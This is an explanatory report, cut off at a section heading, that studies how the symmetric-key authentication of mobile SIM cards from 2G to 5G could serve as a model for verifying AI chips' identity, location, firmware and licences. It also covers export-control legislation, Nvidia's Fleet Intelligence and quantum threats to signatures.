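# SIM-card authentication as a model for verifying AI chips with symmetric keys

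## What has to be verified about AI chips, and why shared secret keys are considered

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Most of the leading ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Developers need tens of thousands of them to train the most capable models, very few companies can make them, and they cannot be copied as software can. Governments therefore find them convenient to control. The United States restricts their export to China, and researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to check whether AI developers follow future rules or treaties. Enforcing those restrictions or checking compliance requires establishing facts about particular chips, often in a foreign data centre whose owner may have reasons to mislead.

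Mobile operators have long dealt with a comparable problem in authenticating SIM cards. Each card holds a secret key that its operator also holds, and when the phone travels abroad, a foreign network can check the card without receiving that key. Inspectors could check AI chips in a similar way. This idea is largely extrapolated from telecom standards and papers on chip governance, and it competes with the public-key methods that chip vendors already use.

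### Four facts about a chip

An inspector, such as an export-control office, a foreign regulator or the staff of a treaty body, would first ask whether a chip is genuine, meaning that it is a real example of the stated model and the specific unit whose serial number appears in the paperwork. A smuggler who had sold a thousand accelerators to a prohibited buyer could replace them with cheap cards bearing copied labels, and a visual count of the racks would still find the expected number.

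A chip's location also has to be verified, because an export licence normally covers a particular buyer and destination, and a chip that has moved may now be illegal. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that reliable location reports would also help honest owners, who could show cheaply that they still have their chips. Governments worried about smuggling through third countries would also have less reason to extend export controls to those countries. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues concede that governments might need extremely high confidence in the reports before relaxing existing controls.

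Firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the customer's own programs, matters because a chip would rely on it to report its own configuration or enforce a limit on its own use. An owner who could replace the firmware could make the chip report anything.

The last fact to verify is whether the chip is licensed. This may mean only that an official file contains an export permit for its serial number, or it may mean what O'Gara and colleagues describe as "offline licensing", in which the chip will not operate without a valid cryptographic licence. They reserve offline licensing for situations where the risks warrant it or the owner is less trusted. Their paper also covers more ambitious goals, such as verifying how much computation a training run used or which chips worked together on it. These goals require much more than an identity check, but a report about a training run is of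 little use if the inspector cannot tell which chip produced it.

### Laws and vendor tools in late 2026

Legislators are mostly asking about chips' location because of smuggling. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing the company's chips had reached China illegally, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything and blamed the supply chain, where the culprit may be several customers removed from Nvidia. He also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, after being obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US Justice Department is investigating. The episode illustrates a practical weakness of physical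 inspections, which is that inspectors can be denied access.

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced in May 2025. The original text directed the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms" (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A June version, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted as a proposed amendment, would give the Secretary one year from enactment to act. After that, any covered chip going to a foreign country, or changing hands within one, would need a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted it.

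*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so under that wording it could meet the requirement with manual inventories and no cryptography. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner with advance notice can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and it also applies to cryptographic checks on a fixed timetable.

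People disagree about whether the tougher options are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this is one legislator's recollection, though Nvidia's later conduct fits it reasonably well.

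The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill already contained it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes party leaders in the House backing chip restrictions in the final text while members were still circulating revised language. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures pass at up to 65%. That is a campaigner's guess, and the measures that pass might not include the Chip Security Act.

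On 30 November 2026, ahead of any legal requirement, Nvidia announced that it would make cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing ("neoclouds") use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the Commerce Department. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For scale, O'Gara and colleagues write that a single frontier developer may use more than 100,000 chips in training.

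Fleet Intelligence began as a management product, and Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists its advertised uses as mapping a fleet, monitoring its health and cryptographically verifying the integrity of GPUs. Before the November announcement, its use was voluntary except for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

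The software estimates a chip's location from its operating data and from network delay, which limits how far away the chip can be. It does not use satellite positioning. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report that relays The Register, adds that every Nvidia data-centre GPU has had a digital certificate since it was made. Readings of power, temperature, configuration and delay are signed with the chip's credentials before the software sends them to an Nvidia server for checking. Four ideas from cryptography are needed to understand what such a signature gives an inspector and what a shared secret key would give instead.

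### Challenges, tags, signatures and certificates

A password is a poor way to check a distant device because anyone who overhears it can reuse it. In a challenge-response protocol, the checker sends a new random number each time, called the challenge, and the device returns an answer that depends on both the challenge and a secret. An eavesdropper who records that challenge 4821 produced the answer 907 can't use that answer when the next challenge is 1356.

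A device can compute the answer as a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag derived from a message and a symmetric key, which the prover and checker both hold. As a toy example, suppose the key is the pair (3, 5) and the rule is to multiply the message by 3, add 5, and keep the remainder after dividing by 11. The message 4 gives 17, so the tag is 6. The checker repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the tags. If an attacker changes the message to 7 in transit, the correct tag becomes 4, which the attacker has a one in eleven chance of guessing without the key. Anyone who sees two different messages with their tags can solve for this toy key. Real systems use functions such as HMAC-SHA-256 with a key of 256 random bits, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for finding that key.

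A public-key signature splits the secret from the means of checking. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

Anyone can check the signature 16 by cubing it and dividing by 33, since 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. This confirms that the holder of the private key signed the message, but doesn't enable the checker to sign another. Here too, real systems need much larger numbers to be secure, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use those factors to work out the private key.

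An inspector still needs to know whose public key they have. A certificate is a statement, such as "the public key (33, 3) belongs to the GPU with serial number 0042", signed by someone the inspector already trusts, in this case the chip vendor. With a single vendor public key, the inspector can check the certificates of millions of chips, take each chip's public key from its certificate, and then check anything that chip signs.

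### How AI accelerators attest today

Attestation is a device's cryptographic statement of its identity and of the firmware or settings it runs. In current accelerators that support it, the vendor places a unique private key in each chip during manufacture and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the chip starts, its hardware hashes the firmware into a fixed-length fingerprint, which changes completely if even one bit of the firmware changes. When a checker sends a random challenge, the chip puts the challenge and the fingerprint into a report and signs the report with its private key.

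The checker then confirms that the certificate leads back to the vendor's public key and that the vendor has not revoked it. It verifies the signature on the report, makes sure that the report contains the challenge it has just sent, and compares the fingerprints with the vendor's list of approved firmware. If everything matches, the checker has good evidence that some genuine chip with that identity produced the report after receiving the challenge, and that it was running known firmware. The report does not establish where the chip was, since it can be relayed from elsewhere. The inspector uses the chip's identity to look up whether it had a licence, unless the firmware itself enforces licensing.

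Vendors often run the checking service themselves, but the cryptography does not require inspectors to use it. A regulator in any country could do the whole check on its own computer with the vendor's public key, the revocation list and the approved fingerprints, and it would hold no secrets worth stealing. It would still have to trust the vendor to have issued certificates only to real chips and to have kept its signing key safe. It would also have to rely on the chip to protect its private key from an owner with laboratory equipment. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical tampering, by attackers up to and including states, as an open problem, and a symmetric key inside the chip would need the same protection.

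### What a large quantum computer would break

Signatures work well today, and the main reason to consider shared secret keys instead is quantum computing. The signatures in today's accelerators typically use elliptic curves. The private key is a large number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* = *dG*, computed by adding together *d* copies of a fixed, public point *G* under the curve's special rule for addition. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a few hundred steps of doubling and adding, but recovering *d* from *Q* on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best known general method for ordinary computers, which is infeasible.

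Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could efficiently do the backward calculation and factor large numbers, which would break both elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA. No publicly known quantum computer is large enough to break real keys. If one existed, its owner could read a chip's public key from the certificate, compute the private key, and sign reports as that chip from anywhere. Worse, the owner could compute the vendor's private key from its public key and issue valid certificates for chips that were never made.

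An enemy can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, but forging a chip's report in 2040 would not affect a check that an inspector completed in 2026. Attestation is at risk because vendors fix some keys and signature circuits in silicon, where a later update may not reach them. Vendors must therefore choose the cryptography before anyone knows when a quantum computer that can break it will arrive.

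Symmetric keys resist quantum attack much better. A device with a 256-bit symmetric key publishes no counterpart to *Q*, and a well-designed MAC has no algebraic structure for Shor's method to exploit. An attacker therefore has to search through 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. The best general quantum search, which Lov Grover published in 1996, reduces the work to roughly the square root, about 2¹²⁸ steps. A quantum computer performing a billion of those steps a second would need about 10²² years, and using a million such machines would shorten the search only a thousandfold. MACs also need little circuitry. Post-quantum signatures are the obvious alternative, since they are designed to resist quantum attack while keeping the public-key arrangement.

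### The checker who can forge

The toy MAC shows the drawback of a symmetric key. The checker verified the tag by computing it, so the checker could also have computed it for a chip that was never switched on. If a vendor gave each of twenty national inspectorates a copy of the keys for the same 100,000 GPUs, there would be two million copies of secrets, and a thief or corrupt official with any one of them could impersonate that key's chip to all the other inspectorates. A smuggled accelerator could then run in a forbidden country while a laptop in the approved data centre answered every challenge correctly. An inspectorate also could not use a suspicious answer as proof in court or before a treaty body, because the chip's owner could reply that the inspectorate had made it up. Signatures avoid both problems because checking them requires no secret.

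Mobile roaming shows at very large scale that someone can check a symmetric key without having it. When a traveller with a French SIM card switches on a phone in Japan, the card contains a long-term secret, the root key *K*. The only other copy is held by the French company that issued the card, the home operator. The Japanese company, the visited network, doesn't have *K*, so it requests an authentication vector from the home operator. This is a one-time package that contains a random challenge and the expected response. The visited network sends the challenge to the card, which computes its response from *K*, and then checks that the two responses match. The package lets the visited network check the card once, but not compute the response to a different challenge. For AI chips, a key holder would keep the root keys, as the home operator does, and the inspector would take the place of the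 visited network.

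## How a home operator lets another network authenticate its SIM

The arrangement dates from GSM, the 2G standard that European operators launched in the early 1990s. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the alliance of standards bodies that now maintains the mobile specifications, kept GSM's challenge-response method for 3G so that operators could upgrade gradually. It also added a way for the SIM card to authenticate the network, which accounts for most of the extra complexity of 3G authentication.

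### The 2G triplet

The home operator keeps its copy of each card's root key in its authentication centre, a protected database. To check a card, a network sends it an unpredictable number, RAND. The card feeds RAND and the root key into an algorithm called A3 and returns the result, SRES. SRES is a message authentication code (MAC), though 3GPP's *Subscriber identity authentication* describes it as a signature. The card also derives a 64-bit cipher key, Kc, from the root key and RAND, which the phone uses to encrypt the radio link.

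In 2G, the authentication vector is a triplet. The home operator picks a RAND, computes the matching SRES and Kc, and sends all three values to the visited network. It normally sends several triplets at once, so that the visited network does not have to query the home operator in another country every time it checks the phone. If the traveller moves to an area served by another of the visited network's databases, the old database passes its unused triplets to the new one.

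The visited network should use each triplet once, but 3GPP lets it reuse old ones when a system failure prevents it from getting new ones. Operators decide how many times. The network cannot reuse them if the home operator replies that the subscriber is unknown or barred. Reuse keeps phones working during an outage, but an eavesdropper who recorded the first exchange could pass the check by replaying the response when the network sends the same RAND again. Without Kc, the eavesdropper still could not use an encrypted connection.

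A more serious weakness is that a 2G card answers any challenge. The card cannot check that RAND came from its home operator or that it is recent, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can pose as a base station, send a challenge and receive an answer.

### What the home operator computes in 3G

In 3G the home operator sends a package of five values, called a quintet, in place of the triplet. The main source for how it works is 3GPP's *3G Security; Security architecture* (2022). To make a quintet, the authentication centre draws a new 128-bit RAND and takes the next value of a 48-bit sequence number, SQN, which it maintains separately for each card. It also fills in a 16-bit management field, AMF. Five functions, f1 to f5, then combine these with the root key K:

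- MAC = f1(K; SQN, RAND, AMF) is a 64-bit tag by which the card can recognise a message from its home operator.
- XRES = f2(K; RAND) is the expected response, between 32 and 128 bits long.
- CK = f3(K; RAND) is a 128-bit cipher key for encrypting traffic.
- IK = f4(K; RAND) is a 128-bit integrity key for detecting altered signalling messages.
- AK = f5(K; RAND) is a 48-bit anonymity key, which hides the sequence number from eavesdroppers.

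The operator packs three of the values into the authentication token:

AUTN = (SQN ⊕ AK) ‖ AMF ‖ MAC

The symbol ‖ means that one string of bits follows another, and ⊕ is the exclusive-or operation (XOR), which flips each bit of SQN wherever AK has a 1. The card recovers SQN by applying the same AK again, which flips those bits back. If SQN were not masked in this way, an eavesdropper who picked up number 5,017 in one place and 5,018 in another could guess that they belonged to the same traveller. Operators can leave AK out if their sequence numbers would not help an eavesdropper identify or track anyone.

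The complete vector consists of RAND, XRES, CK, IK and AUTN, and totals 68 to 80 bytes. It contains neither K nor AK. The scheme is secure only if nobody can work backwards from these values to K, and 3GPP's *Functional algorithm requirements* makes this an explicit condition for each of the five functions. The same document requires that a card with a 3 MHz, 8-bit processor and 300 bytes of working memory be able to do all the calculations in under half a second, so the computation is trivial for any modern chip.

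Operators do not have to use the same functions for f1 to f5. Only the authentication centre and the card run them, and one operator controls both, so 3GPP treats the functions as proprietary to the home operator. The Japanese network compares two strings of bits and does not need to know how the French operator produced them. For operators that would rather not design their own cryptography, 3GPP publishes examples. The best known is MILENAGE, which builds all the functions from the AES block cipher. 3GPP's *Specification of the MILENAGE algorithm set* (2025) describes it in its title as "an example algorithm set". ETSI, the European standards institute that republishes 3GPP's specifications, now has a 256-bit version in its *Specification of the MILENAGE-256 algorithm set* (2026). The 2022 security standard already permitted K to be 128 or 256 bits long.

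### What the SIM checks before it answers

The visited network keeps XRES, CK and IK and sends the phone only RAND and AUTN. The phone passes them to the SIM card, which goes through four steps.

1. It computes AK from K and RAND, and uses it to uncover SQN.
2. It computes f1 over SQN, RAND and AMF with its own copy of K and compares the result with the MAC in AUTN. If they differ, it stops, and the phone reports a failure.
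3. It checks that SQN is in an acceptable range. If it isn't, the card stops here as well and reports a synchronisation failure.
4. It computes RES, CK and IK. RES goes back to the visited network, and the phone keeps the two keys.

The card may compute the fourth step earlier if that is quicker, but it must not release the response until the first three steps have succeeded. The response and the keys depend only on K and RAND, so reusing an old RAND would produce the same response and keys again. The MAC prevents this reuse by tying each RAND to a particular SQN. An attacker can't attach a new SQN to an old RAND without a new MAC.

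The visited network then compares RES with XRES. If they match, it has authenticated the card, and it takes CK and IK from the vector to protect the connection. If they don't, 3GPP requires the visited network to send the home operator a failure report containing the subscriber's identity, the cause, and the RAND, which identifies the vector. The home operator may then cancel the phone's registration, and may keep the report to look for fraud.

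### A French phone registers in Japan

Two-digit arithmetic is enough to illustrate the whole exchange. Suppose that K for one French SIM card is 36, and that each function multiplies its input by K plus the function's number, then keeps the last two digits of the result. Then f1 multiplies the sum of SQN, RAND and AMF by 37, while f2, f3, f4 and f5 multiply RAND by 38, 39, 40 and 41 respectively. Ordinary addition replaces XOR. Like the earlier toy MAC, these functions are useless as cryptography, but they take the right inputs and show where each value goes.

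The traveller switches on the phone in Tokyo. The Japanese network does not recognise it and requests its permanent subscriber number, which the phone has to send unencrypted because the two sides share no key yet. The number identifies the French operator, so the Japanese network asks that operator for authentication vectors. The French operator looks up K and raises the card's counter from 24 to 25. It then draws 53 as RAND, sets AMF to 0 and calculates the first vector.

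| Value | Toy calculation | Toy result | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | drawn at random | 53 | Japanese network and SIM |
| XRES | 38 × 53 = 2,014 | 14 | Japanese network |
| CK | 39 × 53 = 2,067 | 67 | Japanese network |
| IK | 40 × 53 = 2,120 | 20 | Japanese network |
| AK | 41 × 53 = 2,173 | 73 | nobody |
| MAC | 37 × (25 + 53 + 0) = 2,886 | 86 | both, inside AUTN |
| AUTN | 25 + 73 = 98, then AMF and MAC | (98, 0, 86) | Japanese network and SIM |

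It makes a second vector in the same way, with sequence number 26 and RAND 71. This gives an XRES of 98, a CK of 69, an IK of 40 and an AUTN of (37, 0, 89). Both vectors go to Japan in one reply. Real batches can also be small. Radiator Software's *NumVectors*, a product manual page, gives a default of three vectors when the request does not specify a number.

The Japanese network sends the phone 53 and (98, 0, 86). The card multiplies 53 by 41, keeps the last two digits, 73, as AK, and subtracts this from 98 to get the sequence number, 25. It then calculates 37 × (25 + 53 + 0), and the last two digits match the 86 it received. The highest sequence number it has accepted is 24, so 25 is new. The card records 25, returns the last two digits of 38 × 53, which are 14, as its response, and works out 67 and 20 as its session keys. The Japanese network checks that 14 matches the XRES it received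 from France and lets the phone connect. Both ends now have the same two session keys, although nobody has sent them over the radio. The next time the Japanese network wants to authenticate the card, it can use the second vector without contacting France.

An attacker nearby could record the challenge and send it again. The MAC would still be correct, but the card would reject the challenge because it had already accepted sequence number 25. If the attacker changed 98 to 99, so that the sequence number became 26, the card would calculate 37 × (26 + 53 + 0) = 2,923 and get a MAC of 23. The message still contains 86, so the card would reject it too. The attacker has a one in a hundred chance of guessing a two-digit MAC, but the chance of guessing the real 64-bit MAC is about one in 18 billion billion.

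### Keeping the sequence numbers in order

The toy card required each sequence number to be higher than every number it had accepted before. In practice, this rule would cause constant trouble because vectors reach the card in a different order from the one in which the home operator made them. A 3G phone can register separately for calls and for data, and each part of the visited network has its own batch of vectors. Travellers also go back and forth across borders.

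The standard therefore requires the card to accept some numbers out of order. In Vodafone's *Specification of authentication vector handling in serving network nodes*, a change request that the company submitted to 3GPP's security group in September 2000, the card had to be able to accept a number if it was among the last 50 that the home operator had generated. 3GPP had reduced this to the last 32 by the 2022 version of the standard. 3GPP's *USIM Commands*, which specifies the card's side of the exchange, also gives 32 and requires that the number has not been used before. The standard is still being revised, and ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, lists a version from July 2025.

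3GPP suggests doing this with 32 numbered slots. The last five bits of SQN give the slot, and the other 43 bits hold the counter. All vectors in one batch share a slot, the next batch normally gets the next slot, and the card stores the highest counter value it has accepted in each. Suppose the Japanese batch, vectors 25 and 26, belongs to slot 3. After the first check, the traveller flies to Seoul, where the Korean network gets vector 27 in slot 4, and the card accepts it. When the traveller returns to Japan, the network there sends its leftover vector, 26. The card accepts it because 26 is higher than the 25 recorded in slot 3, even though it is lower than 27.

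This works only if each network uses its vectors in order. If the Japanese network had used 26 before 25, the card would have recorded 26 in slot 3 and refused 25 from then on. Vodafone submitted its change request because the detailed specifications for network equipment did not prescribe any order. Networks must now use vectors first in, first out.

The slots also determine how long an unused vector stays valid. A visited network need not delete unused vectors when a phone leaves, since 3GPP considers that keeping them may save signalling if the phone returns. Each vector stops working once the home operator has gone through all 32 slots and the card has accepted a later number in that vector's slot. Operators can also set an age limit. For example, if the home operator takes its numbers from a clock that ticks once a second, a limit of 86,400 makes the card refuse vectors more than a day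 old.

A SIM card has no clock, so it can judge a vector's age only by comparing the vector's sequence number with the newest one it has accepted. If the card has accepted nothing since Monday, a vector issued on Tuesday will still work a month later. The home operator cannot directly cancel that vector. It would first have to get a newer one to the card, either in the same slot or, if there is an age limit, with a number far enough ahead to put the old one past that limit.

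The card also limits how far the counter can jump forward. An attacker who could drive the counter to its maximum might make it start again from zero, and the card would then accept old challenges and produce old keys. In 3GPP's examples, the card rejects any jump of more than 2²⁸, so driving a 43-bit counter to its maximum would take at least 2¹⁵ (32,768) successful authentications.

### When the counters disagree

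The home operator's counter can still fall behind the card's. Suppose the French operator loses its database and restores an old backup in which the counter stands at 20. Its next vector will be number 21, which the card has already accepted. The MAC is correct, which shows that the challenge came from the home operator, but the card rejects the number.

The card returns a package called AUTS instead of a response. AUTS contains the highest number the card has accepted, 27, hidden as before, and a new MAC over that number and the RAND. Two separate functions, f1* and f5*, produce the MAC and the mask, so the package doesn't help anyone attack the normal functions. The visited network can't read or forge AUTS. It forwards AUTS and the RAND to the French operator, which recovers the 27. If the operator's next number would be unacceptable to the card, the operator checks the MAC, sets its counter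 to 27 and sends new vectors that start at 28. The visited network then discards its old vectors for that card.

Without the MAC, anyone on the path could reset the home operator's counter to a value of their choice. The counter's concealment is weaker because the mask depends only on K and RAND. An attacker who replays one recorded challenge twice receives two different counter values under the same mask. XORing them cancels the mask and leaks some information about how far the counter has moved, as Ravishankar Borgaonkar and colleagues showed in 2019. 3GPP responded with an optional fix that also feeds the MAC into the mask, so the mask changes whenever the counter does. ETSI's *Specification of an example algorithm for f5** function for MILENAGE and Tuak* (2026) appears to supply a function for this. (Tuak is another of 3GPP's example sets.) The flaw exposes information about the subscriber's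 activity but does not let attackers answer a challenge.

### One vector for one authentication

3G dropped the 2G exception that let networks fall back on used triplets. 3GPP's *Macro Obtain_Authent_Params_VLR* still lets the operator decide whether to reuse triplets, but forbids reusing quintets. Under 3GPP's *Process Obtain_Authent_Sets_HLR*, the home operator's database returns triplets for 2G subscribers and quintets for 3G subscribers. The ban on reuse is also much easier to enforce in 3G because the card itself rejects a repeated sequence number, while 2G depends on the network's staff and software to follow the rule.

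As an exception for lost messages, the visited network may resend a challenge until it receives any reply. If it gives up, it must delete the vector. The phone stores its last RAND and response so that it can repeat the answer without using the card, which would reject the repeated challenge. It erases them when encryption begins or the connection ends. Vodafone's change request had allowed the network to send each challenge only once, whether or not the attempt succeeded. That rule was simpler, but it would have used up a vector every time a radio message was lost.

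### What unused vectors allow

Suppose that a visited network has *n* unused vectors for a card. It can do the following with them:

- It can authenticate the card up to *n* times, when it likes, without contacting the home operator, provided that the vectors have not gone stale.
- After each authentication it can go on recognising the phone by means of the session keys. A phone that attaches correct tags to its messages must have the current IK, so the network can accept new connections without spending another vector. The home operator limits this by storing a threshold on the card for the amount of data that one set of keys may protect. The phone deletes the keys when it reaches the threshold.
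- It can read and alter whatever CK and IK protect. This is unavoidable, as the visited network is the other end of the encrypted link.
- It can give the vectors to another network, which could use them equally well, because a 3G vector does not name the network it is meant for. 4G and 5G introduced ways to bind it to one.
- It can claim to have authenticated a card that was never there. The vector contains the correct response, so the network could simply copy it into its records. The 3G standard requires it to report failures, but has no matching procedure for proving a success to the home operator, which 5G later added.

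Once the visited network has used the *n* vectors, it has to ask the home operator for more, and the home operator may refuse. The visited network can't create its own challenge, because it can't compute the MAC that the card requires or the response it should expect. It also can't extract K from the vectors, however many it collects, as long as the five functions meet 3GPP's conditions.

The Japanese network also can't impersonate the card to anyone else. If a Korean network wants to check the same card, the French operator draws a new RAND for it, and the Japanese network knows the answers to only *n* of the 2¹²⁸ possible challenges. Even if it had a million vectors, the chance that one of them contained the Korean challenge would be about one in 10³². This is much safer than handing out copies of K.

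### What the 3G standard takes on trust

The 3G standard states what the protocol does not protect. The visited network's equipment is "assumed to be trusted by the user's HE to handle authentication information securely", where HE (home environment) is 3GPP's term for the home operator. 3GPP also assumes that two sets of links are "adequately secure": those between the visited network and the home operator's authentication centre, and those that carry vectors between parts of a visited network. Finally, it assumes that the user trusts the home operator. All of these assumptions were already in Vodafone's change request of September 2000, so they went unchanged for more than twenty years.

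The assumption about the visited network is necessary because a vector contains the answer and the session keys in a usable form. An employee who copies a database of unused vectors can do anything with them that the network could. The links matter too, because anyone who intercepts a vector can use it in the same way. The MAC and the sequence number don't prevent this, because the card cannot check who is presenting the vector. These clauses of the standard do not specify how much security would be adequate.

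The home operator must also be trusted with K, which lets it calculate the session keys for any RAND it sees and answer any challenge as if it were the card. The visited network depends on the home operator too, though 3GPP does not list this among the assumptions. A match shows only that the phone gave the answer the home operator had told the visited network to expect. The check would also succeed if the operator had revealed that answer to somebody without the card.

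## How 4G and 5G limited what a visited network can do with a vector

A 3G home operator that sends vectors abroad can't control where they are used, and can't find out whether the visited network checked the card. 4G dealt with the first problem by tying the session key to one visited network. 5G dealt with the second by having the home operator withhold the key until the visited network sends it the phone's response. The home operator therefore has to be online every time a visited network runs a new authentication.

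### A 3G vector works for whoever holds it

Suppose a small operator on another continent has a roaming agreement with the French operator, and one of its employees is a criminal. The employee requests vectors for a French subscriber who has never been there. The request looks like any other for a newly arrived traveller, so the French operator sends the vectors. An accomplice in Tokyo, where the subscriber is on holiday, sets up a fake base station that broadcasts the Japanese network's name and sends the subscriber's phone the RAND and AUTN from one of the vectors. The MAC is correct and the sequence number is new, so the card responds. The phone now treats the fake station as the Japanese network, and the accomplice has the CK and IK needed to read and alter its traffic.

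Muxiang Zhang and Yuguang Fang described this weakness of 3G authentication in 2005. An attacker with vectors from one corrupted network could use them to impersonate all the others. A large operator has hundreds of roaming partners, so its subscribers depend on the honesty and security of all of them, including those in countries they never visit. The attack works because none of the 3G formulas takes the visited network's identity as an input.

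### 4G ties the session key to one network

In 4G the home operator keeps CK and IK and sends a key derived from them, called KASME:

KASME = KDF(CK, IK; visited network's identity, SQN ⊕ AK)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way calculation that makes a new key from existing keys and other inputs. The phone makes the same calculation with the identity of the network it appears to have reached. If the accomplice in Tokyo now uses a vector that the French operator made for the small operator, the phone calculates with the Japanese network's identity and gets a different key. The accomplice can't compute the phone's key without CK and IK, so the connection fails at the first protected message.

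The accomplice could try to get round this by obtaining a 3G vector and deriving the 4G key from the CK and IK it still contains. The home operator therefore sets one bit of AMF, the "separation bit", to 1 in vectors meant for newer networks. The MAC covers AMF, so an attacker can't change the bit unnoticed. 5G keeps this safeguard, and 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026) requires a phone on a 5G network to check the bit. The safeguard doesn't help a phone that still accepts 3G connections, because an attacker can use the 3G vector over 3G.

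4G did less to protect the home operator. The vector still contained XRES, so a visited network could claim to have authenticated a phone that wasn't there. A dishonest Japanese network could report that a French subscriber had arrived in Tokyo while the phone was in Lyon. The French operator might then route the subscriber's calls and text messages to Japan and pay the Japanese network for roaming services that nobody had used.

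4G home operators also continued to send vectors in batches. According to *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA* (Cremers and Dehnel-Wild, 2019), the protocols before 5G forwarded up to five irrevocable vectors at a time, which allowed the home operator to be offline during the check. The paper cites an earlier proposal to involve the home operator in every 4G authentication, on the grounds that forwarding vectors required too much trust between operators.

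### 5G AKA step by step

5G AKA is one of two authentication methods that 5G operators can choose for SIM cards. The other is EAP-AKA′, in which the home operator checks the response itself. 5G also divides the home operator's work between two systems. A key store (ARPF in the standard) holds the root keys and makes the vectors, and an authentication server (AUSF) deals with visited networks. If the French phone registers in Japan over 5G, the current standard prescribes the following exchange:

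1. The phone sends its identity to the Japanese network, normally in concealed form. The network forwards it to the French operator with its own network name, and the French operator checks that the network is entitled to use that name.
2. The key store makes RAND and AUTN as in 3G, with the separation bit set to 1. It also computes an expected response, XRES\*, and a key, KAUSF, and gives all four values to the authentication server.
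3. The authentication server keeps XRES\* and KAUSF. It computes a hash of XRES\*, called HXRES\*, and sends the Japanese network only RAND, AUTN and HXRES\*.
4. The Japanese network sends RAND and AUTN to the phone. The SIM card makes the same checks as in 3G and gives the phone RES, CK and IK, from which the phone computes RES\* and sends it back.
5. The Japanese network hashes RES\* and compares the result with HXRES\*. If they match, the check has succeeded from its point of view, but it still has no session key.
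6. It sends RES\* to the French authentication server, which compares it with XRES\*. The server may also reject the response because the vector has expired.
7. If the two values match, the server confirms the authentication and sends the session key, KSEAF. If the phone concealed its identity in step 1, the server sends the permanent identity in the same message, and the Japanese network may not provide any service until it has it.

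Basin, Radomirović and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication*, collect the formulas from the standard's annexes. Leaving out constants and length fields, they are:

- XRES\* = KDF(CK, IK; network name, RAND, XRES)
- KAUSF = KDF(CK, IK; network name, SQN ⊕ AK)
- KSEAF = KDF(KAUSF; network name)

3GPP's *A.5 HRES\* and HXRES\* derivation function* defines the hash as the last 128 bits of the SHA-256 output for RAND followed by XRES\*. SHA-256 is public and uses no key, so the Japanese network can compute it too.

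The earlier toy example can be extended to show where these values go. The French operator had drawn 53 as RAND and computed an XRES of 14, a CK of 67, an IK of 20 and a masked sequence number of 98. With the separation bit set, AMF becomes 1 and the MAC becomes 23, so AUTN is (98, 1, 23). Let the Japanese network's name be the number 8, and keep only the last two digits of each result:

- XRES\* = 8 × (67 + 20) + 14 = 710, which gives 10.
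- HXRES\* = (53 + 10)² = 3,969, which gives 69.
- KSEAF = 8 × (67 + 20) + 98 = 794, which gives 94. (This skips the intermediate key.)

The Japanese network receives 53, (98, 1, 23) and 69. The phone answers 10. Because (53 + 10)² ends in 69, the Japanese network accepts the answer and forwards it to the French operator. The French operator finds the same 10 in its records and releases the session key, 94, which the phone has already computed.

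| | 3G | 4G | 5G AKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the visited network compares the response with | XRES | XRES | HXRES\*, a hash of XRES\* |
| Session key | CK and IK, usable by any network | KASME, tied to one network | KSEAF, tied to one network |
| When the visited network gets the key | before the check | before the check | after the home operator has confirmed the response |
| Vectors per request | one or more | one or more | one |
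| What the home operator gets back after a success | no proof | no proof | RES\* |

### Why a visited network cannot make up the response

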